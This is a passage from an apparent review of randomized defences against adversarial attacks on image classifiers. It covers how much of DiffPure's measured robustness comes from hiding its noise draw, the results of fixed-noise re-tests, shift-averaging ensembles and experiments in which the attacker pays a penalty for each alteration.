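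The 2023 bound suggests that a weak attack may explain the rest. If the attacker can defeat each pattern on 33% of photographs, a random choice between two patterns must fail on at least 16.5%, so its accuracy can't exceed 83.5%. The measured 83% is almost at that limit. Either there were hardly any alterations that defeat both patterns, or the attack didn't find them. Later results suggest the second explanation. In the test described earlier, Wang and colleagues brought DiffPure's average accuracy down to 42.54% without fixing the noise.

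### Robustness with and without the random draw

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, divide the measured robustness of such defences into two parts:

$$\text{measured robustness}=\text{robustness with the noise fixed}+\text{randomness residual}$$

For the first part, they use the same noise when they design the attack and when they test it, so the attacker in effect knows the draw. The residual is whatever accuracy the defence gains when the noise changes between design and test. Their results, as percentages of images classified correctly under attack, were as follows:

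| Images | Noise varies, standard attack | Noise varies, averaged attack | Noise fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

With the standard attack, the residual is 48 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on ImageNet, more than half the measured robustness on each. The fixed-noise figure for CIFAR-10 is far below the 67% that Lucas and colleagues found. Some of the difference may be because Lucas and colleagues fixed only the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, while Liu and Wei also fixed the noise it uses during removal.

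The residual is large because the best attack depends heavily on the draw. Liu and Wei compared the alterations that worked best under two different draws and found a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over many draws raised the correlation with the best alteration for a particular draw to only 0.17, because averaging finds a compromise between all the draws and the defence uses just one of them.

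The part of the gain that survives fixed noise has a different cause. For any given noise, the diffusion model brings similar images closer together. A cluster of slightly altered copies with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24, so the change that reached the classifier was much smaller than the one the attacker had made. The model does not work by restoring the original image, since the cleaned images were further from the originals than the attacked ones had been. The more the model shrank small changes, the more robust the defence was. Accuracy under attack was 0.1% at the weakest setting, where small changes shrank to 55% of their size, and 35.3% at the strongest, where they shrank to 20%.

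Liu and Wei call the first part genuine and attribute the residual to "gradient masking", meaning that the randomness hides the best direction of attack. This understates the protection randomness gives if the attacker can't see the draw, because that protection is then as real as it is in matching pennies. The residual therefore combines the matching-pennies gap with the weakness of the attacks researchers have tried so far.

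Re-tests give a rough idea of how much of the measured gain came from weak attacks. DiffPure's inventors reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. According to Liu and Wei, two other teams later estimated it at 46.84% and 45.83% with better attacks, and a third got 16.8% with the noise fixed. About 24 points of the original figure were therefore due to weak attacks. If those later estimates were exact, hiding the random draw from the attacker would be worth between 22 and 30 points. But they are also upper limits on accuracy, and the teams used different set-ups, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

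A defence can also average over a fixed set of changes to the input, with no random draw to keep secret. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift each image by a few pixels in every direction on a fixed list, line up the network's internal representations of the copies and average them. On CIFAR-10, this raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 46.37% to 55.17%. When the attacker knew every shift and could take all of them into account, accuracy was 52.39%, so about two-thirds of the gain survived, at least against this attack.

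### What free attacks leave untested

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker can alter every input without penalty. He has the true labels and usually the whole model, so he could easily tell which inputs are worth attacking, but he has no reason to leave any alone. The experiments therefore don't test an attacker who is penalised for each attempt and so chooses which inputs to attack. Even Pinot and colleagues, whose theory subtracts a penalty for each altered input, report plain accuracy under attack in their experiments.

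Penalising the attacker for each alteration could change the conclusion about their mixture. The earlier calculation limited its accuracy to 47.6% by assuming that the attacker alters the 46% of photographs on which he can fool only the second network. He succeeds on those only 20% of the time, so if a success is worth 1 and each alteration carries a penalty of 0.3, he will leave them alone, and the limit rises to 56.8%. The first network used alone would still score only 46%, because the attacker still gains 0.7 from each successful alteration. The reported 55% would then be possible, although only an experiment could show how close the mixture comes to it.

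Such an experiment needn't be difficult, because Dbouk and Shanbhag already calculate the exact probability that a mixture gets each altered photograph wrong. They would also need to calculate it for the unaltered photograph, and let ARC make a change only when the increase in that probability is greater than the attacker's penalty for the change. The experiment should include single networks and deterministic ensembles, and measure both the attacker's payoff and the error rate, since a mixture can lower one and raise the other.

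Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations of the input hinder an attacker who can send only a few queries. But they add that he may be able to work out which transformations the defence uses and average over them on his own computer, where only computing time limits his attempts. To prevent this, the defender would have to keep changing the set of transformations she draws from.
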